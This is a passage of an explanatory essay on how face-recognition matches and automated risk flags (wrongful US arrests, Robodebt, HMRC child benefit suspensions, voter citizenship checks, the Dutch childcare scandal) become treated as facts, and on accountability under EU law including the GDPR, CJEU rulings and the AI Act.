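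Dillon's case began in November 2023, when a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. The Sheriff's Office ran face searches for the Jacksonville Beach police department, and Dillon, a commercial crabber in his fifties, appeared in a list of possible matches for a grainy surveillance image. He lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers and says he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that he told the police how far away he lived, and that the match was the key evidence they used against his alibi.

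The complaint alleges that the investigating officer left several facts out of his arrest warrant application. The suspect was supposedly a regular customer at the restaurant. A search of licence plate records had indicated that Dillon's vehicles weren't in the county around the date of the incident. Dillon also had distinctive features that the suspect lacked, and the picture was poor. Police arrested him at home in front of his wife, and he pledged the title to his truck to get out of jail. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

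These are one side's allegations. If they are right, the officer removed the doubt, because the software had returned a list and the department's own rules described its results as "strictly investigative leads". The rules required the department to make its own identification, but didn't specify what evidence an officer needed, what he had to tell the judge about the search, or whether a supervisor should review the application first. An officer who wanted to comply could have treated almost any further step as his own identification.

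The Sheriff's Office also arrested Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, over a car theft after another wrong match. Officers brought him to Jacksonville, where he spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped all charges in May 2026. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) describes a 38-year-old man, "Nick", who lost $45,000 and was separated from his daughter by a court order. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) blames officers for treating candidate matches as probable cause, the level of suspicion that American police need for an arrest, instead of leads to investigate.

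### A witness who repeats the match

Police in Dillon's case did seek a second piece of evidence by showing a witness an array of photographs that included Dillon's, but the witness hadn't seen the crime. Police used photo arrays in more than half of the 15 known American wrongful arrests counted in the complaint, and each time they did, the witness chose the wrong person the software had found.

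The complaint explains why this happens. In an ordinary photo array, officers place the suspect's photograph among those of "fillers", innocent people who resemble him. If a tip led the police to an innocent man, he probably looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do. But if a face search led them to him, he was chosen because he resembles the culprit. The fillers were chosen to resemble him rather than the culprit, so they look less like the culprit than he does, and an honest witness will tend to pick him.

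Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the candidate is the culprit, which is odds of 1 to 9. A witness picks the real culprit from an array 60% of the time and an innocent suspect who came from a tip 10% of the time. An identification then multiplies the odds by six, and the chance of guilt rises to 40%. If the innocent suspect came from a face search, the witness might pick him 50% of the time. The identification now multiplies the odds by only 1.2:

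(1/9) × (0.60/0.50) ≈ 0.133

The chance is about 12%, barely more than before. Either way, the case file shows a match and a witness who confirmed it. The doubt can disappear without anyone lying, because an officer can sincerely believe that he has two independent pieces of evidence. Phone location data, a work schedule or a receipt would be better evidence, because they don't depend on what anyone's face looks like.

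### A Tennessee woman in a North Dakota case

Angela Lipps of Tennessee went to jail in July 2025 because police in Fargo, North Dakota, had requested her arrest after a face match. McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that she spent six months there. Her lawsuit alleges that the police used the match as probable cause without any supporting evidence.

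Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026) uses the case of a woman misidentified by facial recognition software to illustrate the trade-off in setting a match threshold. A higher threshold might have spared her, but in her complaint she faults the police rather than the software. If Fargo officers had treated the match as a lead, they would have needed other evidence connecting her to North Dakota before asking anyone to arrest her, even if the software had made the same error.

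Distance made the error more damaging. A local suspect may clear up a mistake in an afternoon, but Lipps was in one state and the investigators were in another. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, faced a similar problem with a warrant from Maryland, a state she had never visited. A search of a national or statewide database will often find lookalikes who live far from the crime. Officers can treat that distance as a reason to doubt the match, but in Dillon's case, according to his complaint, they left it out.

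In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler count Williams as the fourteenth such case in the United States. Nobody knows how many searches led to arrests or how many of those arrests were right. This weakens the argument police could make that 14 or 15 wrongful arrests over several years is very few for a tool that at least 196 agencies could use in the FACES system alone. The known cases are those in which somebody discovered that a search had gone wrong, and a defendant who never learns about the search can't report it. Williams's arrest in June 2021 became public only in April 2026.

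A face search can still provide a useful lead, but only if a detective checks the candidates. Even if the right person is among 20 candidates in only one search out of four, a detective who can rule out the others with a few phone calls may solve crimes that would otherwise remain unsolved.

### The Kentucky ruling

On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue the detective who had arrested him after a wrong face recognition match. He had gone to jail on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque in Florence, Kentucky. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case, drawing on Reuters.

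Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective, Ryan Kilmer, denies wrongdoing and had argued that Osorio hadn't shown a violation of clearly established law. Without such a violation, qualified immunity protects American officials from many claims for damages. Meredith found that Kilmer doesn't have this immunity at this stage, so the case can continue. The ruling doesn't decide whether Kilmer did what Osorio alleges, and judges in other districts don't have to follow it.

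The judge also saw "good reason" to believe that the issuing court would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had given "a full picture" of how he had identified Osorio. A judge who signs a warrant, like the officer who reads "high risk" on a screen, sees only the uncertainty that someone else has passed on. On Osorio's account, the application left out the doubt about the match, and the Florence police had a policy that should have prevented this, since it allowed face matches only as leads.

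Kentucky's own guidance covers the software more fully. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet limits police to algorithms that NIST has evaluated and calls for a minimum accuracy in every demographic group, with the percentage left blank for each agency to fill in. It also requires police to keep records of every face examination, which would help a defendant in Lynch's position. But an algorithm that NIST has evaluated may have done badly, and even one that did well will find lookalikes in a large enough database.

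At least 20 jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have banned police from using face recognition. Detroit and Indiana prohibit an arrest based only on a match and a photo line-up, and a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants.

That last rule closes a gap in the Kentucky judge's wording. A police department could respond to his ruling by showing every match to a witness and calling the result corroboration. Dillon's arrest would have satisfied the ruling, because a witness had picked his photograph.

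## How a flag becomes a fact in public records

The men police arrested after incorrect face matches eventually learned what the evidence against them was, and prosecutors dropped the charges. A flag in an administrative file can last much longer because no trial tests it.

In the invented border agency, the officer wrote "high risk, refused" in the traveller's file, and her score of 0.62 stayed in a server log. Two years later she applies for a student visa. The consulate's staff look her up, but they can't see that she was barely above the threshold or that four of ten models cleared her. They refuse her because of the earlier refusal, and their decision becomes a second record against her.

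An official who finds both records may treat them as independent evidence. Suppose 5% of applicants intend to break the rules and a flag triples the odds, as iBorderCtrl's would according to its reported figures. One flag raises the probability from 5% to about 14%. If the official triples the odds again because of the consulate's record, the probability rises to 32%, although the consulate learned nothing new about the applicant.

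Four large government programmes turned doubtful inferences into official records, and only the Dutch one used machine learning:

| Programme | Main data | Conclusion | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Annual income | The person received too much benefit | Fixed formula |
| Child benefit checks, UK | Airline passenger records | The parent has emigrated | Record matching and a fixed rule |
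| Voter checks, US | Immigration and Social Security records | The voter isn't a citizen | Record matching |
| Childcare benefit checks, Netherlands | Earlier applications | The application is probably wrong | Machine learning |

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the Australian Taxation Office holds income figures for longer periods, often a whole year. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services spread this income evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as what the person had actually earned in each one.

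Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year. She then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, a person earning A$1,000 should get only A$200. The formula therefore finds an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights and a total debt of A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

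The average is correct, but many different patterns of income over the year could produce it, and the formula treats her income as constant. The traveller's 0.62 can hide disagreement between models in the same way.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that the law required the department to use people's actual fortnightly earnings. It adds that people often had to disprove a debt with payslips and bank statements from years earlier, although the department had the power to demand these documents itself. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry's findings, dates some of the alleged overpayments to 2010–11. A casual worker accused in 2016 might have needed payslips from a café that had since closed.

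The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. By the time a file reached a collector, it presumably recorded the estimate from averaged income as a sum owed.

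The scheme began with a pilot in April 2015. The government stopped using averages as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, nearly three years after public criticism became intense, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. A class action, in which the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for these debts, ended the dispute for most people. The government withdrew the debts and promised refunds, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

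The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the first settlement had not taken into account, and the claimants appealed. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is an average of A$3,800 each. The opening summary of Beach's (2026) judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* describes the scheme as a "fiasco in public administration". Some people had gone without food because of it, and some had died by suicide.

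### A flight out and no flight back

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax agency, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who emigrate usually lose it, but HMRC depends on them to report the move and may not hear from a family again until the child turns 16. In August 2025 HMRC began a large search for parents who had emigrated without telling the agency.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that the Home Office matched claimants with airline passenger records and gave HMRC the names of people who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC immediately suspended their payments and wrote to ask for proof that they lived in the UK. HMRC says its staff, not software, made each decision to suspend.

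Airlines send these records before departure, so they include people who never board. Because the search used only flights, a parent who flew to France and came home by ferry seemed to have stayed there. The Home Office warns that travel histories show "an intention to travel" and are not proof of travel, according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*.

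HMRC knew about these limits. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked HMRC's payroll records for signs that a claimant still had a job in the UK, which removed about one match in eight. Even so, 46% of the matches HMRC investigated in the pilot, including those removed by the payroll check, didn't lead to a finding of ineligibility.

For the full rollout, HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process and had to rely on temporary staff, who lacked the experience to judge whether a payslip showed a real job in the UK. The period covered by the travel data also grew from one year to five, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. A caveat everyone involved had accepted on paper now had much less influence on who lost their money.

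One woman lost her payments over a flight she had missed because she was in intensive care with sepsis. Simon Pilbrow of Staines-upon-Thames took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying from Heathrow and back. Two years later he received a letter saying that HMRC had no record of his return. HMRC could have seen in its own payroll records that he worked at Tesco. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* quotes him as saying he was "absolutely raging" about having to show that he lived in the UK.

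HMRC suspended 23,794 claims, fewer than the 35,000 families given in early reports. Its chief executive, Marks (2026), gave the latest results in a September letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. By 27 July HMRC had found about 14,400 of the claimants eligible and 9,300 ineligible, so roughly six in ten of the people whose payments it stopped were entitled to them.

In Northern Ireland the proportion was nine in ten, or 744 of 826. Many people there fly home through Dublin and drive across the border, where no airline records them. An HMRC director told MPs that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which he thought might explain why nobody had noticed the problem. But anyone familiar with the route could have predicted it. Advice NI, a charity that HMRC funds, told The Detail that it would have warned HMRC if asked.

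### When silence counts as proof

To get their payments back, parents at first had to send return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from their doctor. HMRC sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to parents who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area. If a parent didn't reply, HMRC ended the benefit.

At the end of December, HMRC had confirmed about 1,000 people as ineligible, and 10,000 cases were still open. Once the deadlines had passed, the number of ineligible people rose sharply, reaching 9,600 by the end of February. Marks had explained the open cases to the Treasury Committee in January (*Oral evidence*, 2026), telling MPs that a customer who hadn't responded to letters or phone calls "is deemed to have left the country".

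Many of the 9,300 people now recorded as ineligible therefore probably got that label because they didn't answer, though Marks's letter doesn't give the number. A missing reply is some evidence that a parent has left the UK, since a parent who has moved to Spain may never see a letter sent to her old flat in Leeds. But a parent who still lives in the UK may also have failed to reply because she moved house, fell ill or gave up on the form.

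Suppose 9,000 of the 23,800 parents had really left and 90% of them didn't reply, while 5% of the 14,800 still at home didn't reply. Then 8,100 emigrants and 740 residents would have failed to reply. About one in 12 of the parents who didn't reply would wrongly lose the benefit, and nothing in their files would distinguish them from the rest. Parents can ask HMRC to reconsider and then appeal, and by July such requests had reduced the number of people judged ineligible by about 300. This doesn't show that the other 9,300 decisions were right, because a parent who couldn't manage the first form may not manage an appeal.

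HMRC probably also accepted some parents who weren't eligible. After the problems became public, it let parents confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. The National Audit Office thinks this lowered the standard of evidence, so the 14,400 may include some ineligible parents. The totals depend on what HMRC accepted as proof as well as on where people lived.

Whoever makes an accusation normally has to prove it. HMRC could do so only by checking each match, which takes staff time. By stopping payments first, it shifted that work to the families. An internal report noted that suspension had the effect of "prompting customers to contact us", according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. An earlier risk assessment had called the danger of wrongly flagging families "remote" and "tolerable", and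 relied on appeals to correct mistakes.

Even HMRC's count of its own mistakes was unreliable. Marks told MPs in January that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 people as eligible by the end of December. The corrected figure in his September letter is 12,800.

### Voters in an immigration database

American officials have long used a service called SAVE to check whether immigrants qualify for benefits. Lotz (2026), in *Trump administration can use revamped voter screening tool for now, SCOTUS rules*, describes how in 2025 the Trump administration added Social Security data and allowed bulk searches so that states could check their voters' citizenship. SAVE compares records and doesn't use a trained model to predict who is a citizen.

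A Social Security record may show only a person's status when they got their number. A search can therefore find the right person but return an outdated status, as can the face recognition app Mobile Fortify.

Texas announced in October 2025 that SAVE had identified 2,724 possible noncitizens among its more than 18 million registered voters. Counties wrote to these people, who had 30 days to prove their citizenship or lose their registration, though they could get it back later with proof. In Travis County, which includes Austin, officials found that about a quarter of the people flagged had already shown proof of citizenship to the state's driving licence agency.

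A search that makes very few mistakes can still produce a list of suspected non-citizens that includes many citizens. Suppose 2,000 of 18 million voters are not citizens and the search finds them all. If it also wrongly flags one citizen in 25,000, it adds about 720 citizens to the list, and they make up more than a quarter of it.

Voting rights and privacy groups sued over the expansion. Sparkle Sooknanan, a federal judge in Washington, concluded that the administration had acted unlawfully and had "haphazardly combined and repurposed" Americans' data, including unreliable information about citizenship. On 25 September 2026 the Supreme Court nevertheless allowed the government to keep using the system while the case continues. The majority reasoned that the federal government must answer when states ask it to verify a voter's citizenship, and that the lower court had stopped the government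 from using the program it thought best for doing so.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented with two colleagues, thought a pause would do the government little harm, because most states can't carry out systematic purges of their voter rolls in the 90 days before a federal election. She considered the harm of burdening or disenfranchising "even a few lawful voters" greater.

In another ruling, in October, a federal judge in Washington struck down the Justice Department's policy of collecting states' unredacted voter lists to compare them with immigration databases. The voting laws the department relied on were meant to protect the right to vote, not take it away, the judge found, according to Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned*. That ruling is about the department's own collection of the lists. Whether states may use the expanded SAVE depends on the case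 the Supreme Court sent back to continue.

### The Dutch model that learned from past applications

The Dutch tax authority began using machine learning to check childcare benefit applications in 2013. Its model learned from earlier applications that were labelled correct or incorrect, and gave each new one a risk score. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications but had no information about why the scores were high, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). They were in much the same position as the officer who told Weizman he couldn't see what the system had flagged.

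One of the model's inputs was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this discriminatory and unlawful, and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

Once a family was under suspicion, ordinary rules caused much of the harm. Parents had to document what they had paid for childcare. If they couldn't account for part of their own contribution, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit, so a family that had received €15,000 could owe all of it because €300 was unaccounted for. Parents could object and go to court, but the highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

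The tax authority also kept a register of suspected fraud, known by its Dutch initials FSV. It listed more than 270,000 people, many of whom didn't know they were on it. An entry could count against someone who asked to pay a debt in instalments. Officials also passed information from the register to other public bodies, so an untested suspicion could affect decisions there too. The authority closed the register in 2020, and the data protection regulator later fined it another €3.7 million.

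A parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, whose title means "Unprecedented Injustice", blamed officials, politicians and courts. The government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000.

It is uncertain how many of these parents the model selected. Officials found many of the best-known cases by investigating all the customers of a childcare agency at once. The model is partly to blame for which families came under suspicion, but the all-or-nothing rule probably did more to determine the consequences for them.

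### What machine learning adds

Amoore places much of the erasure of doubt inside neural networks, but none of the other three programmes needed a neural network to erase it. Dividing a year's income into equal fortnights was enough to create false debts for hundreds of thousands of people. The doubt disappeared when data moved from an office that knew the data's limits to one that used it for something else. An annual income figure is accurate enough for an annual tax bill but doesn't show what someone earned in a given week. Border officers can use a passenger list before a plane lands, but the list doesn't show where a passenger lives now.

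The scale of flagging is mostly an effect of automation, while machine learning widens the range of people who can come under suspicion. A matching rule can flag people only when it finds a discrepancy, such as a missing return flight, but a trained model can score every applicant, including those whose papers are in order.

Machine learning also makes a shared mistake harder to find. Every averaged debt had the same flaw, so one class action could deal with them all. Pilbrow learned from his letter what HMRC believed and could answer that he had flown home, but a Dutch parent with a high score had no such statement to answer. If a model combines dozens of facts, a hundred families may each get a high score for a different combination, and a lawyer who shows that one score was unfair has proved very little about the others.

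People can't always use the reason for a decision, even when it is simple. The arithmetic behind Robodebt was easy to check, and the government still used it for more than four years. The Dutch regulator didn't need to understand every weight in the model to object to nationality as an input. An inspector can quickly find some faults in a trained model from a list of its inputs, though the list won't reveal that, say, a postcode and a surname together act as a substitute for nationality.

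In the UK travel checks, officials set the boundary between suspicious and ordinary cases at 12 weeks of apparent absence, and MPs can ask them to defend that number. In a trained model, the labels of past cases determine what raises a score, and the boundary can move whenever the agency retrains the model.

Stored flags can then influence future ones. Suppose two districts have 1,000 claimants each, and 10% of the claimants in both have made a mistake. Officials check 200 people in the north and 100 in the south, and record 20 mistakes and 10. If a model treats every unchecked claimant as correct, it will rate northerners as twice as risky. The office sends twice as many inspectors to the north as to the south the following year, and the records again show 20 mistakes and 10. The model's forecast seems right every year, although the districts don't differ. Dividing the mistakes by the number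 of people checked would reveal this, because the rate is 10% in both districts.

HMRC's records would make poor training data for another reason. The National Audit Office sensibly recommends that HMRC analyse how the risk of fraud and error varies between groups, so that it can choose better targets. But if HMRC treats all 9,300 ineligible people as emigrants, its analysis will partly measure which groups don't answer letters. A model trained on those labels would lead HMRC to send more letters to the same groups, and when those people didn't reply, its predictions would appear correct. Marks told MPs that HMRC already uses AI in its tools for spotting risks, though he wasn't referring to the travel checks.

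Machine learning might also have made the travel checks more accurate. With enough cases, a model could have learned that a missing return flight means little when the claimant lives in Belfast and has a British payslip. HMRC now gets a similar result with fixed rules. It has restored the payroll check, added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and no longer investigates people from Northern Ireland over trips through the Republic.

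### The agencies' defence

Agencies reply that they have a duty to recover money paid by mistake, and that any method of finding errors will inconvenience some innocent people. HMRC estimates that fraud and error in child benefit cost £270 million in 2024–25, about 2% of what it paid out. It calculates that the first rollout saved £60 million. Dunton (2026) reports in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* that the head of the National Audit Office, Gareth Davies, thinks HMRC is right to look for new methods and shouldn't let this experience deter it.

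HMRC also argued beforehand that targeted checks would be less of a burden than asking every family to reconfirm its claim. This is probably true of the total effort. If confirming a claim took ten minutes, 6.9 million families would spend 1.15 million hours on it. The 14,400 eligible parents would each have had to spend about 80 hours on their cases to match that. But a suspended payment, unlike a ten-minute form, might leave a family short of money for food.

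The argument also doesn't justify stopping the money before asking claimants. At the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week for a first child, paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for another month would have cost about £1.1 million, or £2.5 million if they had three children each. Either sum is small next to £60 million, and HMRC could have tried to recover it.

Since March 2026, HMRC has given parents at least a month to reply before suspending payments. By late July it had closed about 650 of the new cases and found almost half of those claimants ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. The newer figure is provisional, because more than 3,000 cases were still open and people who don't reply tend to be the last to get a decision. So far, notice and better checks don't seem to have made the search for ineligible claimants less effective.

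HMRC points out that it changed the process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, that complaints stayed low, and that it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. The speed is to its credit, although The Detail says nothing changed until reporters exposed the problem. The low number of complaints is weaker evidence in its favour. HMRC answered more than 22,500 calls about the checks, and a parent who has spent weeks getting her benefit back may not want to file a complaint when the average payment is £63.

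Robodebt is harder to defend. A gap between someone's tax records and the income they reported to the benefits office is a good reason to ask them about it, and some of those people had probably been overpaid. The department could have used income averages to decide whom to ask and then obtained the payslips itself. Instead, it treated an average as the person's actual income unless they could prove otherwise. The scheme has cost the Australian government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News, over three times the amount it unlawfully recovered.

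All of these agencies could also reply that a person who was wrongly flagged can appeal and recover what she lost. HMRC did backdate payments to parents it found eligible, which repairs most of the financial harm, though it doesn't cover overdraft charges from the month without money. A voter can't recover a missed election this way. If a citizen loses her registration in October and proves her citizenship the day after the election, the county can only put her back on the roll for future elections.

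## Who must answer for a label, and how it can be challenged

Many of the British parents whose child benefit stopped got it back by showing that they still lived in the UK. The traveller who scored 0.62 can't prove that she would have gone home, so she has to challenge how the agency reached its refusal. For that she needs records that someone has kept and is obliged to show her.

### An actor and a forum

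Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a profession or the public. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) apply this model to decisions that involve machine learning. They stress that a forum needs an account it can understand and different forums need different information.

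Suppose the traveller appeals to a tribunal, and her file contains only the words "high risk, refused". The officer, the agency and the company that supplied the software give different accounts, all of which may be true. The officer says that the system rated her high risk. The agency says that the system only advises and that the officer decided. The company says that it delivered a number, and that the agency chose to treat everything above 0.60 as high risk.

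The missing number weakens every part of the relationship Bovens describes. The officer's explanation only repeats the label. The tribunal doesn't know that it should ask why the agency set the threshold at 0.60, or how reliable the scores are for her route. Since it can't tell whether the fault lay with the score, the threshold or the officer, it has no basis for imposing consequences on anyone. If the file had shown the score of 0.62 and the threshold of 0.60, the tribunal could have asked about all three.

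In a similar case in Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a company that scores people's creditworthiness. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023), SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that heard her case pointed out that a lender couldn't explain the score either, because it didn't have the information.

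Philosophers discuss a deeper version of this problem, called the responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias argued that it may be unfair to blame anyone for what a machine does if it keeps learning, because its makers and users can neither control nor predict its behaviour. But the traveller's case doesn't depend on such a machine. People chose the threshold and wrote "high risk", and they could have predicted that many visitors who scored 0.62 would go home, but the tribunal has no record of those choices.

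Explanations may even misdirect blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that people may blame a program that gives reasons for its decisions, and so overlook its developers. They may also blame the person it judged. If the agency tells the traveller that it refused her because she had made only one earlier trip, the refusal may sound like something she should have prevented. Lima and colleagues rely partly on experiments in which people blamed a program that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. These experiments support the claim that people may blame the program better than the claim that they may blame the person it judged.

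### Passenger matches before the EU's judges

The most detailed European ruling on flags concerns airline passengers. A Belgian human rights group challenged the law under which passenger information units compare bookings with databases and criteria. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU called the interference with privacy "undeniably serious" but upheld the EU directive, provided that countries apply it narrowly.

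The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The judges concluded that this excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. They reasoned that it might be impossible to find out why such a program had matched a passenger, which could leave that person without an effective way to challenge the result in court. It isn't clear whether the ban covers a model that engineers train once, freeze and have a colleague approve. Such a model doesn't change its own weights, but it may be just as hard to understand.

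After a staff member has reviewed a match, the unit may pass it on only if a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime remains. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result. The unit must document both the automated processing and the review. It must also give reviewers objective criteria, so that passengers with the same match aren't treated differently depending on who is on duty.

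Passengers have a more limited right to information. The authorities don't have to reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must help a person understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to sue. If she sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program works. She must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at stake.

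The CJEU considered uncertainty. It noted that at least five in six matches in 2018 and 2019 had proved incorrect on review (the Commission's percentages give slightly less than that for 2019), and said that the system's suitability depends essentially on this review working properly. But this error rate is for the whole system. The judgment doesn't require the unit to record how often the criterion that picked out a particular passenger had been wrong before.

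*Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) observes that the judges in that case set no limit on false positives and never dealt with the base rate, although someone had raised it at the hearing. They told countries to write clear rules for reviewers but gave little guidance on what those rules should contain. According to the article, the judgment implies that authorities must notify people whose matches a reviewer has confirmed, a duty that neither the directive nor most national laws expressly included. Without such a notice, a passenger wouldn't know that she had anything to challenge.

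### When the score is already the decision

OQ's case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA calculated a score automatically, but a bank made the final decision. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself a decision covered by Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

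The judges relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led lenders to refuse applicants in almost all cases. According to an analysis in Verfassungsblog (2023), the ruling depended on this finding, since it is less obvious that a score alone is a decision. The rule might therefore not cover a company whose clients regularly ignored its scores.

The same reasoning could apply to a public office that buys scores or gets them from another agency. The score probably is the decision, whoever signs the letter, if caseworkers stop payments to 97 of every 100 people flagged, but probably not if they discard about 81 of every 100 flags, as the EU's passenger units did in 2019. The share of flags that officials reject therefore becomes legal evidence, and an office that has never counted its rejections may struggle to show that its staff make the decisions.

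The ruling makes it harder for a scorer and a decision maker to shift responsibility onto each other. Once a score counts as a decision, the scorer must give the person meaningful information about the logic behind it. But a country can still authorise otherwise prohibited automated decisions by law if it includes safeguards, including the right to human intervention and the right to contest the result. The GDPR also doesn't cover police work against crime, which has its own data protection rules.

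OQ had already been given her score but not the reasons for it, and the judgment helps with the reasons. It also cites the GDPR's preamble, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to keep the risk of errors low, but a company can follow that advice without telling anyone how many errors remain.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An explanation of an automated decision can contain very little. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. It also sent her a score indicating that her credit was very good. The Viennese court dealing with her case saw clear signs that the information didn't match what had happened.

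According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment, an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A company can't satisfy this duty by sending a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much different data about her would have changed the result. If the company believes an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides what the customer may see.

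For the traveller, such an explanation might be that with one more previous trip she would have scored 0.58 and avoided the flag. She would learn a reason for the flag and also something about its uncertainty, because she would see how close she came to avoiding it. But she still wouldn't know her best argument, which is that four of ten equally accurate models clear her as she is. The explanation would be true of the model the agency happened to install, but in some of the others an extra trip might hardly matter.

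Her lawyer could reply that nobody can effectively challenge a forecast without knowing how often similar forecasts are wrong. The judgment's stated purpose supports this argument, but its text doesn't mention error rates, so another court would have to extend the judgment to cover them.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's 2024 AI Act comes closer to requiring information about uncertainty. It classes as high-risk most AI systems that assess the danger posed by people who want to enter the EU, or that help decide who gets public benefits. The supplier's instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and which metrics were used to measure its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups.

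This information goes to the agency, not to the traveller, and it describes the system in general. An agency could receive a figure of 75%, like the one reported for the lie detector iBorderCtrl, and still not know that only one flag in seven would be right if 5% of travellers lied. The figure becomes useful to a traveller only if the agency works out how often a flag is right among the people it screens and puts the result in her file.

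The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Suppliers must design each system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits and interpret or disregard its output, and the Act mentions automation bias by name. Research on reviewers suggests that officials' ability to do this in practice depends on how much time and evidence they have.

Under a stricter rule for biometric identification, an agency may not act on a match from a one-to-many search until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each wrongly accepted a lookalike 30% of the time and they erred independently, both would accept it 9% of the time. In reality, both see the same misleading resemblance, so the improvement would be smaller. A wrong match in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum can lead to detention or deportation, but the rule does not apply in these areas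 if EU or national law treats two checks as disproportionate.

The Act's record-keeping rules also leave gaps. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and the agencies using them must generally keep those logs for at least six months. For biometric identification, the Act lists the minimum that the logs must record: when someone used the system, which database it searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The list doesn't include the similarity score. Six months is also short. When the traveller applies for a student visa two years after her refusal, the agency may have lawfully deleted the log containing her score of 0.62, while the words "high risk, refused" are still in her file.

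Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most kinds of high-risk system and applies even when an official took the final decision, so it reaches further than the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. A court could reasonably treat "the score was 0.62 and the threshold 0.60" as part of the system's role, but it could also accept "the system indicated an elevated risk, which the officer considered" as a sufficient explanation.

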